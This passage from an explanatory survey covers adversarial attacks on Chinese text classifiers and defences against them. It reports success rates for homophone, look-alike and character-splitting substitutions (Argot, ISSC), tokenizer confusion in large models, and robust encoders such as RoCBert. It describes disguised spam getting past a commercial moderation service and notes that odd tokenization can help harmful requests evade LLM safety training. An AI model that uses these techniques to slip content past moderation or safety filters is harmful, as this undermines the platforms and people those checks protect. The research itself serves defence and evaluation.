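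Argot can change a word in five ways: replacing characters with look-alikes, splitting characters, replacing by sound (with the near-homophone rules described earlier), swapping the order of characters, and using a synonym. Its black-box search follows the usual procedure, trying all five changes on each important word. If a full pass fails, the search starts another pass from the altered text that lowered the model's confidence most.

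### What Argot achieved

The main test used 15,471 negative and 16,188 positive reviews of hotels, books and electronic products, averaging about 80 characters. Argot attacked character-based and word-based versions of two older kinds of neural network: a CNN, which detects informative short stretches of text, and an LSTM, which processes the text in order. All four models were about 90% accurate before the attack. Argot's black-box success rate ranged from 93.73% against the character-based CNN to 99.73% against the character-based LSTM. The attack changed 9% to 14% of the characters, or roughly seven to eleven in an average review.

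Liu and colleagues tried each change by itself. Look-alikes and sound replacements had the highest success rates on every model. Against the character-based CNN, look-alikes succeeded 80.1% of the time and sound replacements 70.1%. When all five changes were available, Argot used sound replacements the most, probably because a typical character has many more homophones than convincing look-alikes.

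Argot can also be used to cause a particular wrong label. On news articles of about 1,000 characters in five categories, it succeeded 98.73% of the time on average, changing 12.25% of the characters. The hardest case was making the character-based CNN classify education news as sports, where Argot succeeded on 84% of articles but had to change 37% of the characters.

BERT-type models, which are first trained on large amounts of general text, were harder to fool. Argot's success rate against four of them was between 78% and 81%, and the share of characters changed rose to between 32% and 39%. Newer models are harder still to fool. In *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 news texts that Argot had altered to fool BERT, and 17 of them also fooled GPT-4. But in *中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估*, 张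 (2025) tested nine Chinese attacks on ChatGPT, and the most successful had a success rate above 40%.

Liu and colleagues then tested Argot on a commercial moderation service run by a large Chinese internet company. They used it to alter 300 spam text messages without querying the service, and 30% got through. An attacker who could query the service would presumably do better. But the paper doesn't give the share of unaltered messages that got through. If the service already missed one in ten, the disguise would account for only about 20 of the 30 percentage points.

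### A code for sound and shape together

Argot searches for similar sounds and similar shapes separately, so a replacement can match in one respect and be completely wrong in the other. According to Wang, Yang and colleagues, it replaces 骛 (*wù*, "gallop") with either 凳 (*dèng*, "stool"), for its shape, or 物 (*wù*, "thing"), for its sound. Their own attack, ISSC, finds 鹜 (*wù*, "duck"), which is close in both. Native writers often confuse 骛 and 鹜, which differ only at the bottom, where the first has a horse (马) and the second has a bird (鸟).

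ISSC finds such pairs with the Sound-Shape Code, which other researchers developed for correcting Chinese spelling. It describes each character with eleven symbols:

| Symbols | What they record | 骛 | 鹜 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Initial, final and tone | 5J04 | 5J04 |
| 5 | Layout | 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 10 | Stroke shapes at the four corners, plus one extra digit | 18127 | 18127 |
| 11 | Number of strokes | C (12) | E (14) |

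To compare two characters, the program finds the longest run of symbols they share, separately for the sound part and the shape part. 骛 and 鹜 share all four sound symbols and a run of six out of seven shape symbols. This measure is fairly crude. If they had differed only in the middle shape symbol, the longest run would have been three. The program also checks only whether symbols match, so a difference of two strokes counts the same as a difference of ten.

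In one of the paper's examples, both attacks altered 气象台 ("meteorological observatory") in a weather forecast. Argot replaced 象 (*xiàng*, "elephant") with 豚 (*tún*, "piglet"), which looks somewhat similar but sounds nothing like it. ISSC replaced 气 (*qì*, "air") with 乞 (*qǐ*, "beg"), which differs by one stroke and a tone. Either change made the classifier switch from mainland politics to Hong Kong and Macau politics. (Neither is an obvious label for a weather forecast, so this text may have been unusually easy to flip.)

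ISSC also replaces Argot's word-by-word search with an "immune algorithm", loosely modelled on how the body produces antibodies. It maintains 40 altered versions of the text at once and gives each version $X$ a score:

$$S(X) = 1 - P(y \mid X) - \lambda\,\rho(X).$$

Here $P(y \mid X)$ is the victim model's confidence in the correct label, $\rho(X)$ is the share of the 40 versions that differ from $X$ in at most three words, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. Subtracting $\rho$ penalises versions that closely resemble many others, which helps keep the search from converging too early. In each of up to 30 rounds, the program makes further random changes to the better half of the versions and copies words from the best version found so far into the worse half.

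Wang, Yang and colleagues compared ISSC with their own reimplementation of Argot and with three attacks that originated in English, using five datasets and six victim models. The averages over 24 combinations of model and dataset were:

| Attack | Where its substitutes come from | Success rate | Characters changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts from context | 69.1% | 19.2% | 76 |
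| Genetic algorithm | Words with similar vectors | 74.6% | 21.8% | 3,371 |
| Particle swarm | Words with related meanings | 89.9% | 27.0% | 2,931 |
| Argot | Sound, shape, splitting, order, synonyms | 94.7% | 14.9% | 221 |
| ISSC | Sound-Shape Code | 97.3% | 12.3% | 3,707 |

ISSC did at least as well as Argot in all 24 combinations, though its average lead was only 2.6 points. Almost a third of that lead came from a single case, an LSTM trained on news, where ISSC scored 93.0% and Argot 74.0%. ISSC needed about 17 times as many queries per text, which a commercial service could easily detect or block.

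### Better substitutes or a better search?

Both the substitutes and the search method changed between Argot and ISSC, so the averages don't show which change helped. Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested their Sound-Shape substitutes with simpler searches, using BERT as the victim. Comparing those results with earlier attacks on the same model and data separates the two effects fairly well. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of characters changed.

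| Substitutes | Search | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related meanings | Particle swarm | 85.1%, 26.5% | 94.2%, 30.7% |
| Sound-Shape Code | Particle swarm | 87.0%, 18.1% | 89.6%, 17.3% |
| Sound-Shape Code | Importance scores | 87.9%, 22.3% | 88.3%, 23.2% |
| Sound-Shape Code | Immune algorithm | 93.5%, 13.9% | 96.2%, 13.4% |
| Argot's five changes | Argot's own search | 89.4%, 18.7% | 90.4%, 19.4% |

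The first two rows use the same kind of search with different substitutes. Switching from substitutes with related meanings to Sound-Shape substitutes barely raised success on news and lowered it on reviews, but the attack changed far fewer characters. Keeping the Sound-Shape substitutes and replacing importance scores with the immune algorithm raised success by 5.6 points on news and 7.9 on reviews, and reduced the number of changes.

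With the importance-score search, ISSC's substitutes did slightly worse than Argot. ISSC's advantage over Argot therefore seems to come from its search and not from the code, which is the part specific to Chinese. Testing Argot's substitutes with the immune algorithm would settle this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

Script-specific substitutes still seem to matter. BERT-Attack and Argot both rank words and work down the list, but Argot's average success rate was 25.6 points higher with only a few hundred queries. *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence. Its attack, CMAttack, combines substitutes based on sound, shape and meaning. Against BERT on shopping reviews, it succeeded 34.1% of the time with homophones alone and 63.7% with all its substitutes. An improved way of ranking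 the words added only 1.8 to 3.5 points, depending on the dataset. I think these results suggest that a varied set of substitutes accounts for most of the success of an attack that uses few queries, and that a search using many queries then adds several points and reduces the number of edits.

Researchers are still working on better searches. Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm*, choose candidate replacements by how much they differ from the original character in composition, sound and form. Their beam search then keeps several promising, partly altered texts at each step instead of only the best one. This helps when two changes work well together but have little effect alone. The attack lowered the accuracy of a CNN, a recurrent network and BERT by at least 63.84 percentage points on two tasks, and did so more efficiently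 than the attacks it was compared with.

A fall in accuracy differs from a success rate. If a model starts at 90% accuracy, losing 63.84 points means the attack flipped about 71% of the texts the model had right. That is well below Argot's figures, but it is the worst result Xia and Zhang report, and they limited how much the attack could change the text and its meaning.

### Can people read the altered texts?

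In the reading study described earlier, the 25 volunteers also rated how well Argot's 50 altered texts preserved the original meaning, giving them 4.6 out of 5 on average.

The study's other figures, 84% for readability and 91% for the original label, are probably shares of the 1,250 individual answers, since 91% of 25 people would be 22.75 people. The 25 answers about each text aren't independent, which makes the margin of error on the 84% harder to estimate. It would be about two points if all 1,250 answers were independent, but about ten points if the readers always agreed, because the study would then in effect contain only 50 observations.

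A more serious problem is that nobody in the study read the texts used to attack BERT. Zhang and colleagues had already published the same figures in 2020, when they had attacked only CNNs and LSTMs and typically changed around a tenth of the characters. The later BERT attacks changed about a third, which surely makes those texts harder to understand. The study also mixed all five kinds of change, so it gives no separate figure for split characters or look-alikes.

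Wang, Yang and colleagues relied on two automatic measures instead of human readers. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the altered text with the original, and perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a language model. Both are poor substitutes for a reader here. A model that doesn't recognise 狠 as a slip for 很 will treat it as a change of meaning, while a fluent synonym that does change the meaning can score well. In their tests, BERT-Attack produced the most predictable text, as expected, since it takes its substitutes from a language model.

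The paper's samples suggest that readability varies a lot. One customer complained that a laptop was 稍微重了点 ("a little heavy"). Argot replaced 重 (*zhòng*, "heavy") with 中 (*zhōng*, "middle"), removing the word the complaint depends on. A reader could still work out the meaning from a later remark that the laptop should be half a *jin* (250 grams) lighter. ISSC left the complaint unchanged and altered 原故 ("reason") to 愿故, which hardly anyone would struggle to read.

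Wang, Liu and colleagues provide better evidence because they also measured how well people classify the unaltered texts. On four datasets, the attack lowered human accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.4 points. On hotel reviews, human accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.6%, while BERT's fell from 94.5% to 32.3%. People did notice the changes, and their fluency ratings for the hotel reviews dropped from 4.8 to 4.0.

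Even this test required only a label. In one altered review, 进不去 ("can't get in") became 进步u去, with 步 replacing 不 ("not") and a Latin "u" spelling out the end of the syllable. This begins with 进步, the ordinary word for "progress", which may be why the classifier switched from negative to positive. A reader who stumbled over the altered word could still label the review correctly, because the rest complains about how hard the computer is to set up.

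## Word segmentation as a weak point in Chinese models

Altering one character can also change where words seem to begin and end, as when 进不去 becomes 进步u去. This matters most for word-based models, which rely on a segmenter, a program that divides Chinese text into words. Character-based models don't use one.

### How a segmenter works

Jieba is a popular free segmenter. Liu and colleagues used it to prepare text for their word-based classifiers, and Argot itself uses it to choose which words to alter. Jieba's documentation on GitHub describes a method with three steps:

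1. Find every dictionary word that occurs anywhere in the sentence.
2. Of all the ways to build the sentence from these words, choose the most probable, judging by how common each word is.
3. Where this leaves characters that belong to no longer word, guess whether they form a new one.

In step 2, the probability of a division into words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the product of the words' own probabilities:

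$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2) \times \dots \times P(w_n).$$

A twelve-character sentence has eleven gaps that might each be a word boundary, so it can be divided in 2,048 ways. Jieba avoids checking them all by finding the best division from each position to the end of the sentence and reusing the results.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 赌博 (*dǔbó*, "gambling") has a probability of 0.00002, and that 赌 ("bet") and 博 ("broad") each have a probability of 0.00001 as separate words. Splitting 赌博 into two words gives a probability of 0.00001 × 0.00001, or one in ten billion. The whole word is 200,000 times more probable, so Jieba doesn't split it.

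Now an attacker replaces 赌 with its look-alike 堵 ("block"). The dictionary has no word 堵博, so step 2 can only produce 堵 and 博 separately. Step 3 then uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that labels each character as the beginning (B), middle (M) or end (E) of a word, or as a single-character word (S). For two characters the choice is between BE, one word, and SS, two words. The model multiplies the probability of each label, given the label before it, by the probability of seeing that character under that label:

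| Labels | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BE | 0.7 × 0.0002 × 0.9 × 0.0003 | 0.000000038 |
| SS | 0.3 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.0002 | 0.000000003 |

With these numbers, Jieba would treat 堵博 as a new word. This is reasonable, but the classifier has no vector for 堵博 and treats it as unknown. With SS, the classifier would have received "block" and "broad" instead. Either way, it no longer receives the vector for "gambling". A character-based classifier loses 赌 but keeps 博, which is still some evidence of gambling because it also occurs in words such as 博彩 ("betting").

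### Tests of segmenters

The example assumes that an unusual character confuses the segmenter, and researchers have tested this directly. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language software, made five kinds of change to a standard collection of segmented Chinese text and ran eight segmenters on the results. F1 here runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the segmenter's words match the correct ones. The averages were:

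| Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a new name that forms a word with the character before it | 91.5 | 88.4 |
| Replace a number | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| Repeat a verb, as in 看 to 看一看 ("look") | 89.8 | 85.6 |
| Expand a short form, as in 中国 ("China") to 中华人民共和国 ("People's Republic of China") | 92.3 | 86.4 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 91.7 | 89.3 |

The name change is the closest to a character-level attack. In 我朝小明挥了挥手 ("I waved at Xiao Ming"), *TextFlint* replaces 小明 with 向明 (Xiang Ming). 朝 ("at") and the first character of the new name now form the word 朝向 ("towards"), so a segmenter may produce 朝向 and 明 instead of 朝 and 向明.

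A three-point drop in F1 can reflect errors in many sentences, because F1 counts every word and the change affects only one or two per sentence. If the segmenter gets two words wrong in a 25-word sentence, F1 falls by eight points, so an average drop of three would mean that the new name caused errors in about two sentences out of five. Scores also fell for neural segmenters. The best one dropped from 95.7 to 92.9, compared with 82.1 to 78.4 for a simple program that always takes the longest dictionary word.

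Better segmenters have the same weak spots to a lesser degree. *RethinkCWS* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested eight segmenters on seven datasets. Those built on BERT averaged an F1 of 97, but did much worse on long words and on words that their training data divided inconsistently. Such inconsistency is hard to avoid because experts disagree about what counts as a word. For example, the name 姚明 (Yao Ming) is one word in one standard dataset and two in another (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?*).

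None of these tests measured whether a segmentation error made a program that used the segmented text fail. The way a name is divided may not affect a classifier's output, but an attacker will choose words whose segmentation does.

### Word-based and character-based models under attack

In Argot, Liu and colleagues attacked both kinds of model, so the results can be compared. They used targeted attacks, which aimed for a particular wrong label, on the news classifiers and untargeted attacks, where any wrong label would do, on the review classifiers. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of characters changed. The targeted figures are averages over all 20 combinations of original and target category.

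| Attack | Victim | Character-based | Word-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, black-box | CNN | 98.0%, 20% | 99.4%, 5% |
| Targeted, white-box | CNN | 99.3%, 11% | 99.5%, 4% |
| Untargeted, black-box | CNN | 93.7%, 14% | 98.3%, 9% |
| Untargeted, black-box | LSTM | 99.7%, 13% | 99.1%, 9% |
| Untargeted, white-box | CNN | 99.7%, 10% | 97.9%, 13% |
| Untargeted, white-box | LSTM | 99.9%, 10% | 99.0%, 12% |

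The targeted black-box attacks needed fewer changes to fool the word-based model than the character-based one in all 20 combinations, and on average only a quarter as many. The hardest attack on the character-based model, getting it to classify education news as sports news, required changing 37% of the characters, compared with 10% for the word-based model. In the untargeted white-box attacks, however, the character-based models were fooled slightly more often and with fewer changes.

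The reversal probably comes more from the attack than from the models. An attacker who has a model's weights can still use the black-box method, so white-box access should never make an attack worse. But against the word-based review classifiers, Argot's white-box method changed 12% or 13% of characters, compared with 9% for the black-box method. The white-box method ranks words by the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector. The black-box method uses importance scores, which seem to have identified better targets.

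In the white-box attacks on character-based models, Argot also ranked and changed single characters instead of whole words. This could explain part of the drop from 13% or 14% to 10%.

When each review classifier faces whichever attack needs fewer changes, the attacker has to change 9% of the characters to fool the word-based ones and 10% to fool the character-based ones, which is practically a tie. On news, the same comparison gives 4% and 11%, so the word-based model was clearly more fragile there. The news tests differed from the review tests in text length, number of categories and the attacker's goal, any of which could explain the larger gap.

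Liu and colleagues conclude that character-based models are generally more robust, and suggest this is because attacks break the segmentation and produce unknown words. The conclusion seems too broad given the reviews. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't count how many altered words became unknown. Their best evidence for it is that Argot relied more on swapping characters against word-based models, and more on look-alikes against character-based ones. Swapping 赌博 to 博赌 removes a word from a word-based model's input, but a character-based model still receives both characters.

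Meng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that unknown words cause problems, although they tested only ordinary text. They compared word-based and character-based versions of the same models on text prediction, translation, sentence matching and classification. The character-based versions did better in almost every comparison. In classification, they led by 0.16 to 1.09 percentage points on four of the five datasets and trailed by 0.05 points on the other.

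In one experiment, word-based and character-based versions of a classifier were trained on restaurant reviews and tested on product reviews. The word-based version was 81.28% accurate and the character-based version 83.33%. 11.79% of the test sentences contained a word missing from the word-based version's vocabulary, but only 0.56% contained an unknown character. Removing sentences with unknown words from the data narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model.

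A two-point gap is small compared with what Argot achieved, but the unknown words in ordinary text are mostly rare, and the label seldom depends on them. An attacker, however, can make the most important word in the sentence unknown.

### Attacking without breaking up words

Models without a word segmenter are still vulnerable to attack. Chinese BERT reads one character at a time, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (2020) reports that classifiers built on it fail under both white-box and black-box attacks.

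In *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* (2020), Li, Shao and colleagues attacked the same kind of classifier with longer substitutes. English attacks often use BERT to generate replacement words, but Chinese BERT generates only single characters, and changing one character of a longer word often produces nonsense. The researchers therefore trained a new version of BERT on "pieces", stretches of text that a tokenizer learned from raw Chinese without a segmenter. Of its 60,000 pieces, 9% were single characters, 44% had two characters and the rest were longer, including phrases such as 这个问题 ("this problem").

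The attack ranks the pieces of a text by importance score and tries the new model's top 12 replacements for each. For 今天 ("today"), the replacements include the synonym 今日, the longer 今天的 ("today's") and the single character 今 ("now"). Li and colleagues compared this attack with replacing characters and replacing words, using 200 texts from each of four datasets. Each cell under an attack gives the classifier's accuracy after the attack, then human judges' fluency rating of the altered texts, out of 5.

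| Dataset | Accuracy before | Characters | Words | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IflyTek (119 topics) | 60.0% | 9.0%, 4.2 | 10.0%, 4.3 | 11.0%, 4.5 |
| Weibo (8 emotions) | 92.0% | 27.0%, 4.0 | 30.0%, 4.0 | 35.0%, 4.2 |
| Sogou (12 topics) | 93.5% | 15.0%, 3.8 | 16.0%, 3.9 | 18.5%, 4.2 |
| Law34 (34 kinds of court decision) | 93.0% | 10.0%, 4.5 | 11.0%, 4.6 | 12.0%, 4.8 |

Pieces produced the most fluent text on every dataset and reduced accuracy slightly less, though most of the accuracy differences were only a few texts out of 200. The judges also rated unaltered texts, but the paper doesn't give those scores, so it's unclear how much the attack reduced fluency.

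These substitutes don't look like typing errors, so a spelling corrector would have nothing to correct. But they can change the meaning. In one court case, the attack replaced 打伤 ("beat and injured") with 重伤 ("seriously injured"), and the classifier's label changed from intentional injury to drunk driving. The new label is wrong, but the altered text also contradicts the next sentence, which describes the injury as minor.

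### Tokenizers that join characters

Large language models don't use a segmenter, but their tokenizers can cause a similar problem. As with 涩情, changing 赌博 to 堵博 may turn one token into two. Both tokens are in the vocabulary, but the model receives a wrong character and loses the usual token for "gambling". *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports that models from the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 families struggled with typographical variation, but typing errors also change both characters and tokens, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

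Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, separated the two effects by writing sentences that had no wrong characters but that tokenizers were likely to divide in the wrong place. In 多吃葡萄牙会疼 ("eat a lot of grapes and your teeth will hurt"), for example, the characters for "grapes" (葡萄) and "teeth" (牙) together spell "Portugal" (葡萄牙). Jieba would at least compare the probabilities of different ways to divide the whole sentence. A byte-pair tokenizer applies its learned merges in a fixed order, so if "Portugal" is in its vocabulary, it may join the three characters regardless of context.

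Wang and colleagues wrote 44 Chinese sentences by hand, based on the vocabularies of four open model families, and asked a question about each. The open models got 80% to 98% of the questions wrong. GPT-4 did best of the 12 models, getting 50% wrong. To get a similar effect in English, the researchers had to delete spaces, as in "movestable" for "moves table".

They then automated the method. A program searched Qwen-7B's vocabulary for pairs of words where the end of one and the start of the next form a third word. For example, 老虎机 ("slot machine") followed by 会觉得 ("would feel") contains 机会 ("chance"). GPT-4 wrote sentences and questions from 8,000 of these pairs. The researchers kept those where the misleading word appeared as a token in both Qwen-7B's input and its answer, and a manual check left 231.

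| Model | Wrong answers out of 231 |
|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 185 (80%) |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 93 (40%) |
| GPT-4 | 89 (39%) |
| GPT-4o | 75 (32%) |
| ERNIE-3.5 | 51 (22%) |

Qwen-7B's score is high because the researchers selected sentences that it had got wrong. Even so, the same model made only 160 errors when they accessed it through an online service, so small differences in how a model runs can matter. The result for Qwen1.5-72B is more informative. It has the same Chinese vocabulary as Qwen-7B, so both models received the same wrong tokens in the cases where only the larger one succeeded. A capable enough model can often recover from bad segmentation.

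The errors may not all come from tokenization. Wang and colleagues extracted vocabularies only from open models, so they didn't establish that GPT-4o or ERNIE divided these sentences wrongly. Some of the sentences are also hard to read, and a person might see "Portugal" first too. Researchers could measure how much of the error rate comes from tokenization by comparing the models' answers with human answers to the same questions, or with the models' answers to similar sentences without a misleading word.

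*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that language models still understand text split into non-standard tokens, although such splits can help harmful requests get past safety training. If the same is true of Chinese, a large model would understand 赌博 fairly well when it is split into two tokens, and most of the loss of understanding caused by 堵博 would come from the wrong character rather than the split.

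## Encoders that read sound and shape: ChineseBERT and RoCBert

An encoder such as BERT normally looks up each character's vector by an arbitrary number, so 赌 ("bet") and 堵 ("block") can have unrelated vectors even though they sound the same and look almost the same. Some researchers have therefore built encoders that also take in each character's sound and shape. If similar characters have similar vectors, swapping one for the other should change the model's input only slightly.

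### Similar characters, similar vectors

The swap of 很 ("very") for 狠 ("ruthless") shows how this could work. Suppose a model has two numbers for what it has learned about each character's use, and its designers add two for sound and two for shape (all invented here):

| Character | Learned use | Sound | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 很 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| 狠 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

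$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With only the learned numbers, the similarity of 很 and 狠 is 0. With all six numbers, it is (0 + 1 + 0.96)/3, or about 0.65.

However, the model still receives the learned embedding for "ruthless". The extra features help only if the model's later layers have learned in training to rely on sound and shape when a character doesn't fit the sentence.

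*Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) reports that look-alike pairs such as 戊 and 戌 had an average similarity of 0.01 in a model that looks characters up by number. The average was 0.26 in a model that reads pictures of the characters, which is still far below 1.

### ChineseBERT

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ChineseBERT*, gave each character three vectors:

- The character vector is the usual one, which the model looks up by number.
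- The glyph vector comes from pictures of the character in three fonts, each 24 by 24 pixels. One layer of the network turns all the pixels into a vector.
- The pinyin vector comes from the letters of the character's Pinyin, followed by a symbol for the tone. A small network examines each pair of neighbouring symbols and keeps the strongest responses.

Both 很 and 狠 are spelled h-e-n-3, so their pinyin vectors are identical. 情 (*qíng*) and 琴 (*qín*) share the pairs "qi" and "in" but end differently, so theirs should be partly alike. The model joins the three vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W$:

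$$e = W\,[\,e_{\text{character}};\ e_{\text{glyph}};\ e_{\text{pinyin}}\,].$$

In the smaller of the model's two versions, this turns 2,304 numbers into 768, which then go into an ordinary BERT network.

ChineseBERT's training program hides about 15% of the text, usually whole words, and the model predicts what is missing. The program also swaps a few characters for random ones, but these seldom sound or look like the originals, so the training doesn't specifically teach the model that 狠 might stand for 很.

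Sun and colleagues wanted ChineseBERT to understand ordinary text better, not to resist attacks, and they didn't test it against any. They added shape and sound because a component can hint at a character's meaning and some characters have two readings, such as 乐 (*lè*, "happy", or *yuè*, "music"). The features did help. In a test of finding names in text, F1 was 81.7 with both features and 79.8 without them. On short news items, ChineseBERT classified 59.0% correctly, compared with 56.9% for the best BERT and RoBERTa models of the same size. On product and hotel reviews, where all the models scored above 95%, it gained almost nothing.

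### RoCBert

*RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) is an encoder designed for attacked text. It also combines learned, sound and shape vectors, but builds them differently. The sound vector is the sum of the vectors for the letters in the character's Pinyin. Since a sum ignores order, 多 (*duō*, "many") and 都 (*dōu*, "all") get the same sound vector.

An existing image-recognition network produces the shape vector from a 32-by-32-pixel picture of the character. Before the main training, Su and colleagues trained the shape vectors separately so that a character's vector would be close to those of its look-alikes. For a split character, they added the vectors of the two halves, so the sum for 火 and 乍 should be close to the vector for 炸.

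ChineseBERT mixes its three vectors before the text enters the network. RoCBert adds sound and shape at one early layer, after the model has begun to combine information from the surrounding characters. The weight RoCBert gives each feature can therefore depend on the sentence.

The bigger difference is in training. RoCBert sees ordinary sentences together with attacked versions, which a program creates as follows:

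1. Choose about 15% of the characters, favouring words that a language model finds informative.
2. Make a random change to each. The program can substitute a homophone (ignoring tone), a look-alike, a synonym, the Pinyin or a similar symbol. It can also split or delete the character, insert another beside it, or swap it with its neighbour.
3. With a probability of 30%, make another change on top of the last one, and repeat this step.

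Step 3 can turn 科比 ("Kobe") into "kebi" and then "keb1". Su and colleagues chose a rate of 15% because human annotators found it was the highest that didn't make the text harder to read.

The model then learns by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of a sentence and its attacked version together and pushes different sentences apart. For sentence $i$ in a batch of $N$, the training program minimises

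$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_i, \tilde{h}_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(h_i, h_j)/\tau}},$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of the clean sentence and $\tilde{h}_i$ that of its attacked version. The top of the fraction rewards closeness between the two. The bottom penalises closeness to other sentences, without which the model could simply give every sentence the same vector. The constant $\tau$ is 0.01, which makes the objective very strict: raising a similarity by 0.05 multiplies its term by $e^5$, or about 148. RoCBert also does the same fill-in-the-blank exercise as ChineseBERT, with equal weight.

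All this happens during pretraining, on two terabytes of unlabelled text. The method behind HED-COLD adds disguised sentences only when fine-tuning a classifier.

### Scores on clean and attacked text

Su and colleagues fine-tuned RoCBert and five other encoders on clean training data for five tasks. They then attacked each encoder with Argot, changing at most 20% of the characters. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text, then accuracy under attack. "BERT" is a standard Chinese version.

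| Task | BERT | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | 91.3%, 44.5% | 91.0%, 47.8% | 91.5%, 68.4% |
| What is a news item about? | 57.4%, 40.8% | 57.7%, 50.3% | 58.6%, 52.2% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 75.1%, 51.1% | 73.8%, 52.4% | 75.5%, 62.2% |
| Do keywords fit an abstract? | 81.5%, 53.4% | 81.8%, 53.8% | 83.8%, 63.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 80.8%, 44.3% | 81.4%, 47.2% | 81.3%, 55.2% |
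| Average | 77.2%, 46.8% | 77.1%, 50.3% | 78.1%, 60.2% |

Under attack, ChineseBERT averaged 3.5 points higher than BERT, but more than half of that gain came from the news task. RoCBert gained another 9.9 points without losing accuracy on clean text. It also averaged 65.5% under TextFooler, compared with ChineseBERT's 57.8%, and 73.9% compared with 67.9% under the program that generated RoCBert's training examples. But Argot still lowered RoCBert's accuracy on reviews by 23 points.

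Su and colleagues also tested the encoders on messages people had sent to a chat service. About 90% of the toxic messages were disguised. After fine-tuning on similar messages, RoCBert classified 87.1% correctly, compared with 85.9% for the best other encoder of its size. The test set had only about 400 messages, so the difference is about five. ChineseBERT did no better than BERT on this test.

### Features or training?

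RoCBert differs from ordinary BERT in both its features and its training. To separate the two, Su and colleagues trained reduced versions on a million texts each and tested them on news classification:

| Version | Clean | Under Argot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Without sound | 54.7% | 42.1% |
| Without shape | 53.4% | 41.9% |
| Without fill-in-the-blank training | 55.0% | 39.3% |
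| Without contrastive training | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Removing contrastive training lowered the score under attack by 10.8 points, about four times as much as removing either feature. Using attacked sentences seems to matter, because contrastive training that instead added random noise inside the network rarely helped. The table may understate the value of the features, because no version dropped both. Many characters that look alike also sound alike, so one feature can partly make up for the loss of the other.

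The similarly named *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found the features more useful. It built a graph of 7,707 characters, linking those that sound or look alike, and derived a vector for each character from its links. It added these vectors to existing BERT models during fine-tuning, and added attacked texts to the training data, including the intermediate versions that an attack produces before it succeeds. The next table shows how often the TextBugger search, with Chinese homophones and look-alikes as substitutes, then fooled BERT on film reviews.

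| Model | Success, at most 20% of characters changed | Success, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.2% | 78.8% |
| With graph vectors | 50.3% | 71.5% |
| With attacked training texts | 48.0% | 68.0% |
| With both, simply joined | 19.4% | 73.2% |
| With both, and extra layers to combine them | 29.2% | 36.4% |

Sound and shape features and training on attacked texts helped about equally when used alone, and far more together. This may be because attacked examples train the model to use these features, which clean text seldom does. How a model combines the features also matters. Simply joining them gave the best protection against small changes, but almost none when an attacker changed more of the text.

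Zhang and colleagues also retested ChineseBERT, which has the features but no attacked training texts, and describe its improvement over ordinary models as very limited. Their numbers are more mixed than that. With at most 20% of characters changed, the same attack succeeded this often:

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | ChineseBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and hotel reviews | 69.3% | 54.2% | 42.7% |
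| Film reviews | 60.2% | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| News | 43.2% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| Inference between sentences | 36.0% | 37.1% | 35.3% |

ChineseBERT was clearly better than RoBERTa on one dataset and worse on two. Sound and shape features alone therefore seem to be an unreliable defence, while training on attacked text works more consistently and makes better use of those features.

RoChBert's protection lowered accuracy on clean text in the inference task, from 71.6% to about 67.5% when training included either of the two targeted attacks. Clean-text accuracy hardly changed on the other three tasks.

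### Attacks missing from the training data

RoChBert was also harder to fool than BERT with an attack it had not been trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained it on texts from TextBugger and attacked it with PWWS, another English method that ranks words differently. On product and hotel reviews, PWWS succeeded 28.1% of the time, compared with 67.7% against undefended BERT. Training on PWWS itself brought no advantage, as the attack then succeeded 31.6% of the time.

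This is a fairly easy test, because both attacks used the same kinds of substitute and differed only in how they searched. RoCBert's test was also fairly easy, because its training data included all five of Argot's kinds of change, although Su and colleagues didn't train it on Argot's output. These results show that the defences can cope with a new search method. They don't show how the defences would handle a new kind of change, such as mergers like 酱紫, which neither program for generating training texts produces. Zhang and colleagues also left out splitting and inserted characters, arguing that simple rules could filter them.

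Later work has the same limit. *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (2024) adds a graph of character variations to several Chinese models, both in fine-tuning and in pretraining on attacked text. This made every model more robust, but the paper leaves attacks other than character variation to future work.

### One code for all homophones

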